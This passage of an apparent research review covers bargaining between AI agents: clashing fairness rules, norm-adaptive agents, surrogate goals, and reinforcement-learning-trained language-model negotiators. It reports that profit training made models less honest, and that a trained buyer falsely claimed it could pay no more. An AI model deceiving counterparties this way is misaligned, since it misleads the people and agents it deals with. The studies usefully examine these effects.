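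None of the four rules has every property theorists want. For example, the Nash and utilitarian rules can leave a player worse off when some agreement becomes more valuable. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can change its choice when an option nobody would have picked is removed.

Suppose the first player's agent is utilitarian and the second's is egalitarian. One plays B and the other plays S, so both get nothing. They also get nothing if we swap the rules, even though each agent is then trying to reach the other's favourite agreement.

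### Testing agents on partners they have not met

Stastny and colleagues tested this in four environments. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid picking up coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both do best if they leave each other's coins alone.

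The other two environments are bargaining problems. One is a repeated game of B and S, and the other is an asymmetric Coin Game. In the Coin Game, some coins can only be collected by both players together and benefit one player more, while others are reserved for a single player. The players' combined payoff is highest if they always collect the shared coins. A rule that also values equality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin of its own.

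The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. LOLA takes the partner's learning into account and has no explicit welfare function. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, first trains a pair of cooperative policies that maximise a chosen welfare function, and a separate policy for punishment. During play, the agent simulates what a cooperative partner would have done and compares the resulting reward with the reward from the partner's actual move. If the comparison indicates a defection, the agent switches to punishment for a period that it estimates by simulating the game ahead.

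The original algorithm always maximised the total payoff. Stastny and colleagues allowed any welfare function, and trained some agents to maximise the total and others to maximise the total minus a penalty for unequal recent rewards. Their punishment policy is meant to minimise the partner's reward.

Measuring success by one welfare function would favour the agents that trained on it. For each pair, the researchers therefore calculated

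(w(outcome) − w(failure)) / (w(best outcome) − w(failure))

for every welfare function w used in that environment, and kept the highest value. With the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, both agreements in the game of B and S score 1 and a mismatch scores 0. A pair that agrees on B half the time and otherwise fails gets 0.5. The measure isn't entirely neutral, since the fair coin gets only 0.9 unless the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is also on the list.

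In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents that trained separately usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, agents scored slightly lower in cross-play than in self-play when they had the same welfare function, and much lower when they had different ones. The following scores are for approximate Markov tit-for-tat in the asymmetric Coin Game. "Either" means a flexible agent that accepts both rules.

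| Rule of agent in one seat | Other agent utilitarian | Other agent inequity-averse | Other agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two rules scored 0.12 in one seating and 0.92 in the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the game suggests a reason. An inequity-averse agent in the disadvantaged seat takes extra coins that its utilitarian partner doesn't think it should have. When the utilitarian agent has that seat, it never asks for extra coins, so it doesn't matter that its partner would allow them. In this game, different ideas of fairness seem to cause trouble mainly when each agent's idea favours itself.

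In the game of B and S, separate runs of LOLA settled on different agreements and failed when the researchers paired them, although nobody had given them different principles. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents behaved in an egalitarian way. The researchers labelled the ones slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", and the labels made little difference to the scores. They also discarded some training runs, including some in the game of B and S where tit-for-tat agents trained on the total payoff but learned the equal agreement. The experiments therefore show what happens when agents follow different rules, but not how often training would produce such agents.

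### Mistaking fairness for defection

In the asymmetric Coin Game, a utilitarian agent expects its partner to go only for shared coins. When an inequity-averse partner takes a coin of its own to reduce the gap, the utilitarian agent treats this as defection and punishes it. The utilitarian agent can punish by refusing to help collect shared coins, which gives the partner grounds to punish in return. Both end up with little, even though neither tried to cheat.

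In the game of B and S, approximate Markov tit-for-tat has the opposite problem. It does not treat a mismatch as defection and has no other way to react to one, so the agents keep choosing differently.

Stastny and colleagues also derive an upper limit on what such agents can earn. Suppose again that the first player is utilitarian and the second egalitarian, and that each policy is one half of a Nash equilibrium. The first player can't get more than 2 per round against the egalitarian policy, because otherwise (2, 2) would not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, the second player can't get more than 1 against the utilitarian policy. When they play each other, they therefore earn at most (2, 1) per round. Stastny and colleagues claim such a limit for both ways of assigning the rules to the players, but the proof works only when each player's rule favours that player. With the rules swapped,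 an egalitarian first player could earn 4 per round by switching permanently to B once its partner chose B.

Agents can do much worse than the ceiling if they punish permanently. The first player hurts the second most by playing B, and the second hurts the first most by playing S. Each player also uses that move to insist on its favourite, so an observer could not tell punishment from insistence.

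### Agents that accept several rules

To solve both problems, Stastny and colleagues gave their agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. They call such agents norm-adaptive. The new version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat works as follows:

1. The agent picks a welfare function from its set, at random or in order of preference, and plays the matching cooperative policy.
2. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its own set.
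3. If the partner is defecting rather than following another rule, the agent punishes it as before.

In B and S, these agents failed to coordinate only when their two sets shared no rule. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the pair that scored 0.12 reached 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent became flexible and 0.91 when the utilitarian one did.

If agents notice a mismatch after one round and draw from two rules with equal probability, two flexible agents match half the time, so they lose one round on average before they agree. They then settle on B or S equally often, for an average of (3, 1.5) per round. A fair coin would give the same average, but the agents would have to share it.

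Two norm-adaptive agents may come to play alike within an encounter, but their designers wrote both the list of rules and the procedure for switching between them, so this is not convergence through learning.

### Why principals may prefer stubborn agents

A flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up with the inflexible agent's terms. In the game of B and S, suppose that each principal, the person or firm an agent represents, chooses between an agent that accepts both rules and one that accepts only the rule that favours its principal. Leaving out the few rounds lost in the search, the payoffs are:

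| First principal's agent | Second principal's agent stubborn | Second principal's agent flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Flexible | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

Each principal gains a third by making its agent stubborn if the other's agent is flexible, but does better with a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn. This is the hawk–dove game of Arigapudi and colleagues with g equal to one third, so under the replicator equation one side would almost always end up stubborn and the other flexible. Flexibility prevents failure to agree, but it can also let the stubborn side keep exploiting the flexible one.

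As a compromise, principals might have an agent accept both rules but draw its favourite nine times out of ten. Against a partner that draws evenly, this doesn't delay agreement, and the agent gets its favourite terms 90 per cent of the time. But if both agents do it, they match in only 18 per cent of rounds and lose between four and five rounds on average before agreeing.

Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and exploitability. If an agent's policy lets a stubborn partner earn more than the ceiling, the partner has a reason to be stubborn, and the original agreement is no longer an equilibrium.

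Other simulations also show the advantage of not adapting. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), which used a version of the same game, an agent that always played its best response won its preferred agreement against every kind of learner. When two such agents met, neither had a reason to change, even when they earned nothing. Language models seem to be more flexible. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that they accepted most offers in a trading game, whereas agents programmed with Bayesian statistics often refused.

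### If the agents don't know each other's rewards

All these results assume that each agent knows the other's rewards. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat needs those rewards to compute total welfare and to decide whether a move was a defection. If it had to rely on the partner's report, the partner could lie. In the game of B and S, the second player could claim that S is worth 4 instead of 2, which would raise the apparent total for S to 6 and lead a utilitarian partner to switch to S. Lies can also change the outcome under scale-free rules. If the second player claimed that B was worth only 0.5, the Nash rule would choose B one time in six instead of half the time.

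The agents also need the same, correct model of their environment. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), for example, a negotiator trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once rivals competed for the same customers. A second version, trained with rivals, avoided this problem but failed because its inputs had different values in deployment than in training. A partner could easily have mistaken either agent's behaviour for a disagreement about fairness.

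Stastny and colleagues also assume that no principal insists on an agreement that no impartial rule would allow. They think this is realistic because principals know that insisting on one could prevent a deal. But the table of stubborn and flexible agents suggests that principals have less reason to avoid such demands if they expect the other side to give way.

### Renegotiating a failed deal

Agents can reduce the harm from disagreement by settling in advance what happens if they fail to agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the agents' instructions that never leave anyone worse off than the original instructions would have, and sometimes leave someone better off. For example, two parties about to fight over a territory could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, with each party as likely to get the territory as it would have been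 in a war.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default, such as "always play B". It checks whether the other program is also set up to renegotiate and works out what outcome the two defaults would produce. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they play their defaults.

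The players may still disagree about which improvement to choose, which is the original problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each player's program specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a common rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees every player at least the lowest payoff that player would get in any efficient agreement.

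In the game of B and S, those payoffs are 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. The players could get them from a lottery that picks B, S or no deal with a one-third chance each. Both would prefer a fair coin flip between B and S, but the theorem does not guarantee that they would get it.

The first player can accept (2, 1) without encouraging the second to hold out, since the second would get at least 1 in any efficient agreement. If the first player also accepted (2, 2), the second would have a reason to refuse anything else. The guaranteed payoffs equal Stastny and colleagues' upper limit for two inflexible agents, so renegotiation secures as much as an agent can offer without becoming exploitable.

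This guarantee requires that the programs can read each other's code exactly, that all payoffs are known, and that players don't expect anyone to punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. Competing companies are unlikely to let each other inspect their agents, and a neural network is hard to check even with full access.

Enforceable contracts are a more practical form of commitment. They can make agents keep their promises, but the agents still have to agree on what to promise. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), GPT-4.1 played a trading game with a weaker model, Qwen-3-30B, which kept only 6 per cent of its promises to pay for help. When a program enforced their contracts, joint rewards stayed high, although GPT-4.1 gave up some of its own score.

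### Making threats less harmful

Researchers appear to have tested only one safe Pareto improvement with language models, the surrogate goal, which reduces the harm when someone carries out a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival that threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business owner leaves the market. The owner could instruct an agent to care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 of its own money as about preventing the advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, but the owner isn't harmed if the rival does so.

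The agent must respond to a surrogate threat as it would to an ordinary one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this in 101 scenarios with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning came closest to matching the responses, followed by a method with three prompts. In the first, the model is asked whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. In the second, it translates that threat into an ordinary one, and in the third, it responds to the translation. The third prompt leaves out the original threat, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that burning money is harmless.

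The three-prompt method also had fewer side effects. In other situations where money might burn, it changed the models' decisions by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The experiment tested only how an agent responds to a written threat. The idea also depends on a rival believing in the surrogate goal and changing its threats, which the experiment did not test. Surrogate goals also don't prevent disagreement. They might help when agents punish each other over different ideas of fairness, but only if the agents can replace their punishments with harmless ones.

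### Language models with different ideas of fairness

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains two language models on different welfare functions and then lets them negotiate. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes close. In its simulations of medical triage, an agent that followed ethical rules from reference documents negotiated with an agent that either had no such guidance or was deliberately biased. But only one agent in each negotiation had an ethical framework, so the simulations don't show how agents with different conceptions of fairness negotiate.

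Another experiment, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), assigned objectives to both sides. The simulated drivers agreed in 69.4 per cent of 1,080 trials, and settings with a fairness objective generally did better than those with two aggressive drivers. Fairness therefore seems to work better than aggression, but this doesn't show what happens when two kinds of fairness conflict.

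Researchers have also had language models play games like that of B and S. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that over repeated rounds Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), models that could exchange messages coordinated less well overall than those that could not. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired different models and found that the agreement large models reached depended on each model's seat, not on which model it was. The seat may have worked like a tag that decides who gets more, but the favoured option was also listed first, so the models may simply have preferred the first label.

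These experiments provide little evidence about normative disagreement if the game is symmetric. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), for example, the two agreements have payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10), so every impartial rule for choosing between them would accept taking turns.

Language models may already share an informal fairness rule of splitting equally, but it can be wasteful. In the negotiations over shared resources in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents asked for the same amount in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. The agents had different projects, and an unequal division would often have served both better. Training every agent to split equally would prevent some disagreements, but it would also rule out these better divisions.

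Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to discuss which principle to use, instead of giving them a fixed list. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) tried something similar with language models that represented personas with conflicting values. Failed negotiations earned no reward, and the agreement rate rose from about 92 to 97 per cent over 1,900 training steps, mostly within the first 500. These figures come from training, so we don't know whether the models would agree as often with negotiators trained separately.

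## How does training change the way language models bargain?

Developers who train a language model to negotiate choose its partner and its reward. The partner can be a copy of the model, a fixed opponent, a rival that learns at the same time, or a varied population. The reward can be the model's own profit or both sides' combined gain. Some of these choices make models bargain more alike, while others mainly teach one model to take more from a partner that can't adapt.

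### Early self-play

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues introduced Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players talk about how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player knows only what the items are worth to itself, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Models trained through self-play gradually moved away from language that people can understand, even when they had first been trained on human conversations.

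In 2023, Fu and colleagues had two models haggle and a critic model comment, then added transcripts of good negotiations to the next prompt as examples, without changing the model's weights. Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that only one side adapted at a time. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) report in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* that only strong models improved in this way.

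Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to Deal or No Deal to test how much the reward matters. If a player's items are worth X points to it and the other player's items are worth Y points to the other, the first player's reward was

X + λ × Y.

A player's reward is its own points when λ = 0, both players' total when λ = 1, and its lead over the other player when λ = −1. In each round of training, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the conversations with above-average rewards. They repeated this up to ten times. The table shows how often games ended in a deal and how often the outcome was efficient.

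| Reward | Tested with | Deals, before and after | Efficient outcomes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | A copy | 7%, 96% | 2%, 46% |
| Own points | People | 13%, 77% | 9%, 49% |
| Total points | A copy | 7%, 91% | 6%, 90% |
| Total points | People | 33%, 64% | 16%, 38% |

Much of the improvement came from learning to play by the rules, since the untrained model often broke them or invented items. Whether agents were trained on their own points or on the total made little difference to the total in self-play. Two agents trained on their own points earned 11.6 points together, and two trained on the total earned 12.1, out of a possible average of 15. The agents trained on the total reached efficient outcomes nine times out of ten with a copy of themselves but fewer than four times out of ten with people. Human mistakes explain part of this drop. The agents may also have relied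 on habits that only a copy shared.

With λ = −1, the model learned to reach agreements with a copy of itself, but it did no better against GPT-4. In early tests with people, it often failed to reach an agreement.

Training the model to maximize its own points also shortened its conversations and reduced its vocabulary, while training it to maximize the players' combined points made conversations longer. Liao and colleagues found little sign that self-play had taught the model any negotiating tactics.

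### Why knowing more earned less

Before training any models, Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested how five existing models handle private information. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over ten cheap groceries. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously send a message and name a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's reservation price is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00, so a profitable deal is always possible.

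Each agent knows its own reservation price and either its counterpart's price or the range that price comes from. Each model played 80 negotiations in each of four information conditions. The table gives the seller's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Both know | Only seller knows | Only buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1% | 28.7% | 68.2% | 47.3% |
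| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 28.1% | 63.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.5% | 32.7% | 61.8% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.9% | 40.8% | 66.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.6% | 41.7% | 64.3% | 59.6% |

In all five models, the agent that knew both prices took less of the surplus than the uninformed agent, whether it was buying or selling. Game theory predicts that the informed agent will take most of it. The informed agents did worse even though they tried to use their advantage. They averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 on an honesty scale from 0 to 4, which means they mostly made misleading claims without quite lying. The uninformed agents were a little too trusting, with credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.69, where 2 is neutral.

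Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side gives way to an extreme opening offer. A rice seller that knows only the range might ask for $3.00, even if this buyer can pay at most $2.40. The buyer knows the seller would accept $1.30, but still raises its bid towards the ask. Elsewhere they attribute the result to concessions by the trusting, uninformed side, which doesn't fit the prices. An informed agent can also work out the fair midpoint, and if it opens close to that price, it has little left to concede. The experiment did not test either explanation.

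The theoretical prediction also assumes a different kind of negotiation, in which an informed bargainer gains by making a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, or by waiting despite a penalty for delay to show that it can hold out. Here both sides make offers at the same time, and there is no penalty for delay until the last round. The researchers got similar results in a few preliminary runs with alternating offers, but those runs used only cheap goods.

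### Training one side for profit

The team then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. In each run they trained either the buyer or the seller against a fixed, untrained copy of the same model. The trained side knew both prices, while its partner knew only a range.

The agents were trained with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, which limit the size of each update differently. In both, the model plays the same scenario 16 times, and training makes the choices from the better attempts more likely. The table compares the trained agents with the untrained model in the same scenarios. Prices and earnings are shown as fractions of the surplus.

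| Trained side | Method | Price shift in its favour | Change in its earnings | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | 0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

Training taught the informed side to use its advantage. The CISPO seller raised prices more than the GRPO seller but earned less, because its rate of agreement fell by 28 percentage points, while the GRPO seller's fell by 13. The untrained buyer it faced had taken 63 per cent of the surplus before the seller was trained. Afterwards the buyer lost money on average, because it often agreed to pay more than the rice or salt was worth to it.

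The reward depended only on the price and did not specifically favor deception. But the partner couldn't check a claim about costs, and the two agents never met again, so a false claim could raise the reward without lowering it later. Lying might increase the reward less if the agents met repeatedly or could check each other's claims afterwards.

The size of the effect also depends on how the training uses rewards. The researchers had replaced each reward with its rank among the 16 attempts. When they used the rewards themselves, the CISPO buyer's loss of honesty halved to 0.18, while the GRPO buyer's was still 0.30. The untrained seller's honesty score also fell by about 0.1 in the CISPO buyer's negotiations, so some of the buyer's change may come from how the conversations went. The GRPO results are cleaner evidence that training for profit reduced honesty in this model.

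### One model on both sides

In a third set of runs, one model was trained to play both buyer and seller. In each training negotiation, it was randomly assigned a role and an information condition, and it bargained against the current version of itself.

When both sides used these weights, most prices moved towards the seller, by up to 0.22 of the surplus. The agents also closed fewer deals than two untrained ones. With CISPO and an informed buyer, for example, total gains fell from 90 to 83 per cent of the available surplus. The main text gives the largest loss from joint training as 14 percentage points, but the appendix gives this figure for a trained seller with an untrained buyer and reports a loss of 8 points for two trained agents.

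Training hardly changed the messages. In one negotiation over a bag of salt worth at most $6.17 to the buyer, the trained seller wrote that it wanted a fair price for both sides and asked for $7.00. They closed at $6.50 in the second round, so the buyer lost 33 cents. In the same scenario, the untrained seller sent an equally polite message but asked for $5.50.

Training probably teaches the agents to hold out because each role is rewarded only for its own profit, and holding out raises that profit as long as the partner gives way. Both roles therefore learn to hold out, and deals fail when neither yields. A reward for the joint gain could have prevented these failures, but it would have been the same at every agreed price, so it wouldn't have taught the agents any particular way to divide the gain.

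When the trained model played against an untrained one, it shifted the price two to three times as far when selling as when buying, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues don't explain why. They trained only one base model this way, and another might favour buyers. Their experiment also didn't involve two rivals with separate weights, unlike Chang's, in which the responder learned to refuse poor offers.

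### A buyer that learned to hold out

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy goods listed on Amazon. The seller was an untrained version of the same model, and software blocked any offer below its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's arithmetic mistakes. "Verifiable" means that a formula computes the reward and no person or model has to judge the conversation. For a deal at price P, the reward was

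(B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget and C the seller's cost. If the budget is $50 and the cost is $30, a price of $35 earns 0.75. Walking away earned zero. An offer above the budget ended the talks and cost the buyer a full point, and so did a badly formatted reply. In some scenarios the cost was higher than the budget, and the buyer did best to walk away.

Liu and colleagues describe four phases in the buyer's 60 rounds of training:

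1. **Rounds 0 to 12.** The untrained buyer had opened close to its budget. It quickly learned to open much lower, which brought better prices.
2. **Rounds 12 to 20.** It opened so low that talks dragged on and sellers walked away. Agreements fell to their lowest rate, and the reward stopped rising.
3. **Rounds 20 to 30.** It raised its opening offers slightly, and the rate of agreement recovered.
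4. **Rounds 30 to 60.** It lowered its opening offers again, but this time about 90 per cent of the possible deals still closed, after longer conversations.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to growing skill at persuasion. But the seller never changed, so the buyer may instead have learned how long this seller would keep talking and how far it would lower its price. In their example, the trained buyer has a budget of $56. It opens at $10, moves to $25 and then $30, and falsely tells the seller that it can go no higher. The seller accepts.

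The buyer earned an average reward of 0.77 on new products against the kind of seller it had trained with, while GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort earned 0.40. The next table shows how both did against other sellers. The last three sellers are hostile characters that the researchers created by changing the seller's prompt.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, new to the trained buyer | 0.41 | 0.18 |
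| Begs for a higher price | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insults and threatens | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Refuses nearly every offer | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The result against GPT-5.4 is the strongest evidence that the buyer learned something general, because this seller is a different model. The trained buyer more than doubled its own gain, but its hard style caused more of the possible trades to fail. It reached a deal with GPT-5.4 in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent when GPT-5.4 bargained with itself.

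### Copying a teacher, then chasing a reward

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then learned from rewards by bargaining with GPT-4.1, which was not trained further.

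The researchers chose a fixed opponent because it gives the learner a stable target. They also worried that two models learning from each other would settle into a degenerate pattern, as happened with the shared weights in the salt example.

Imitation made the models tougher. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 22 to 41 per cent in the deals it closed, while the proportion of possible deals that the larger model closed as a seller fell from 97 to 49 per cent. The second stage undid both changes, lowering the smaller model's share to 20 per cent and raising the larger model's closing rate to 99 per cent. The pattern was similar against o3-mini, which neither model had trained against.

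Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was zero for walking away and positive for almost any profitable deal. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' buyer also got zero reward for walking away and still learned to hold out. The two experiments used different models, opponents and preparation, so it is hard to say why their results differed.

The reward seems to explain one kind of mistake. Bergemann and colleagues scored both a deal at a loss and a refusal as zero for profit. Where no profitable deal was possible, the smaller model sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 4 per cent of cases before training, 0.5 per cent after imitation and 4 per cent after the second stage. Liu and colleagues penalised offers above the budget, and their buyer almost stopped making them.

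Imitation also made each model more consistent across prices. Before it, the models' share of the surplus was 15 to 25 percentage points larger when they bought expensive items than when they bought cheap ones. Afterwards the gap was 7 to 9 points, even against o3-mini. Although both models copied the same teacher, the smaller one's rate of agreement when selling to GPT-4.1 fell by about 10 points, while the larger one's fell by 48.

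### Recognising a counterpart's style

Liu and colleagues' buyer learned how to deal with one seller, whereas *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a way to train an agent to work out what kind of counterpart it has. Its bargaining game uses second-hand goods from Craigslist and gives each side a target price, a reservation price and one of three hidden personas. A "patient" negotiator concedes slowly and will walk away, a "balanced" one answers concessions with concessions, and an "urgent" one concedes quickly to get a deal.

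One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, plays both sides. Because the personas vary, it meets a range of styles even in self-play. It takes two steps in each turn:

1. It guesses the other side's persona from the conversation so far.
2. It chooses its next move on the assumption that the guess is right.

Training alternates between the two steps every ten updates. The second step is rewarded when it leads to a good price, but the first, guessing the counterpart's persona, needs a reward of its own, and in real negotiations nobody reveals the correct persona. The researchers therefore wait for the counterpart's next message and have the model calculate how probable that message would be if the guess were correct. If a buyer suddenly raises its bid by a third, for example, the guess "urgent" gets a higher reward than "patient" because an urgent buyer is more likely to do this. The agent became better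 at identifying personas, although it was never given the correct ones during training.

The researchers compared the agent with four others built on the same model. Three relied on prompts that told them to reason before acting (ReAct), criticise their own moves (Reflexion), or form theories about the opponent (Hypothetical Minds). The fourth was a ReAct agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play. A score of 0 means the agent got its reservation price or no deal, and a score of 1 means it got its target price. The table shows cross-play scores averaged over all five opponents.

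| Agent | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Reflexion | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| Hypothetical Minds | −0.20 | 0.23 |
| ReAct with reinforcement learning | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| EpiAgent | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The three prompted agents had negative averages as buyers because they sometimes paid more than their own limit.

As a buyer, EpiAgent earned more than the ordinary learner against every seller, and four of the five sellers also earned more with EpiAgent than with the ordinary learner. Its advantage therefore did not come from leaving sellers with less. Against a ReAct seller, for instance, the ordinary learner scored 0.10 and the seller 0.18, while EpiAgent scored 0.16 and the seller 0.23. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation in the results. The ReAct seller still earned less with EpiAgent than with an untrained ReAct buyer, against which it scored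 0.33.

To test whether EpiAgent's guesses about the persona mattered, the researchers replaced them with a random persona or the true one in negotiations against a ReAct agent. As a buyer, EpiAgent scored 0.01 with a random persona, 0.16 with its own guess and 0.20 with the true persona. As a seller, it scored 0.41, 0.43 and 0.51, so its own guesses helped much less in that role.

Training the guesses was also essential. A version that made guesses but trained only its moves averaged 0.20 as a seller, below the ordinary learner, which made no explicit guesses.

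All these opponents used the same base model and the same three personas, so the test shows that EpiAgent can handle different decision-making styles, but not whether it would recognise one it had never encountered. The personas also stayed the same throughout a negotiation, so the counterparts' styles could not converge.

### Do trained models become more alike?

EpiAgent introduces the personas partly because it holds that language models tend to drift towards an average style when they play roles, but it doesn't measure this drift. If the drift exists, it comes from the data that all such models learned from before they bargained with each other.

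Training can also make models less alike. Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sellers from Google's Gemma 4 family with the same reward and against the same two fixed buyers, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The sellers negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms and tried to maximise their own benefit. The researchers then tested them against two other buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The table shows how often a seller's first message named at least one term.

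| Size of seller (effective parameters) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 4.5 billion | 4.4% | 20.7% |
| 12 billion | 2.4% | 76.6% |
| 31 billion | 26.0% | 99.7% |

Before training, all four models usually began with small talk. After training, the two largest usually opened with a detailed proposal that favoured themselves, while the smallest still almost never did. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores also grew, from about 0.12 to 0.16. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once at this learning rate and chose this measure of openings after seeing the results, and the two smallest models differ in architecture from the two largest. Still, training with the same partners and the same reward clearly didn't lead the models to bargain in the same style.

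In Piche and colleagues' games, by contrast, all the models trained on their own rewards became greedy. Claiming every item is an obvious way to get more in those games. A contract with ten terms can be profitable in many ways, so training is less likely to lead models to the same style.

The reward and the partner don't fully determine how much a seller exploits its buyer. In Tabacof and Joglekar's main runs, which used a low learning rate, the buyer's losses were 88 and 93 per cent of what the two largest sellers gained. With a learning rate three times as high and about half as many training steps, the losses were 55 and 48 per cent of the gains, and the two sides together earned more than before training.

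When trained at ten times the original rate, the smallest seller became a narrower exploiter. It gained mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as its training partners, and learned little about bargaining with Claude. An average over both buyers would have hidden this difference. The joint gain did not detectably change, and 92 per cent of the seller's messages contained stray fragments of computer code.

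Bergemann and colleagues recommend a varied population of partners, which might prevent such specialisation. A pool of two buyers provides little variety, and variety alone may not be enough, since Sunder and colleagues' meta-agent used the same sequence against all four of its partners. EpiAgent's personas are an easier way to add variety, and its separate reward for recognising them gives the agent an incentive to treat its counterparts differently.

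Of these training methods, self-play narrows the range of bargaining styles most reliably, but only because both sides have the same weights. An agent trained to imitate a teacher picks up some of the teacher's habits, but other differences remain. A fixed partner cannot adapt to the learner, so training for profit against one tends to make the learner better at exploitation, unless the negotiation offers joint gains that the learner happens to find. Training on the joint gain removes the incentive to exploit, but Liao and colleagues' agents lost much of their efficiency when their partner was no longer a copy of themselves. Advantage Alignment produced agents that are harder to exploit, although it also relied on self-play.

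No one appears to have trained two separate language models together with one rewarded only for its own profit and the other also rewarded for its counterpart's. Sunder and colleagues did this with much smaller networks, and the selfish and prosocial agents kept different bargaining styles.

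## What happens when different language-model agents share a market?

Researchers have put language-model agents with different instructions or underlying models into one market and compared their earnings. Most of those agents learned nothing from one deal to the next, so the comparisons show which differences between agents affect earnings but not whether the differences shrink. In a few other experiments, agents kept notes or copied one another.

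### A tournament of prompts

The largest comparison is a competition run by MIT researchers, who published the results in the journal PNAS in June 2026. People wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and every agent negotiated with every other. There were over 180,000 negotiations in total, according to the press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026). *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, analysed about 120,000.

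The agents of 253 entrants bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and the terms of a job. All ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so their styles differed only because their prompts did. Entrants could test and revise their prompts before the final round, but the agents had no memory of earlier deals, so any learning was done by the entrants.

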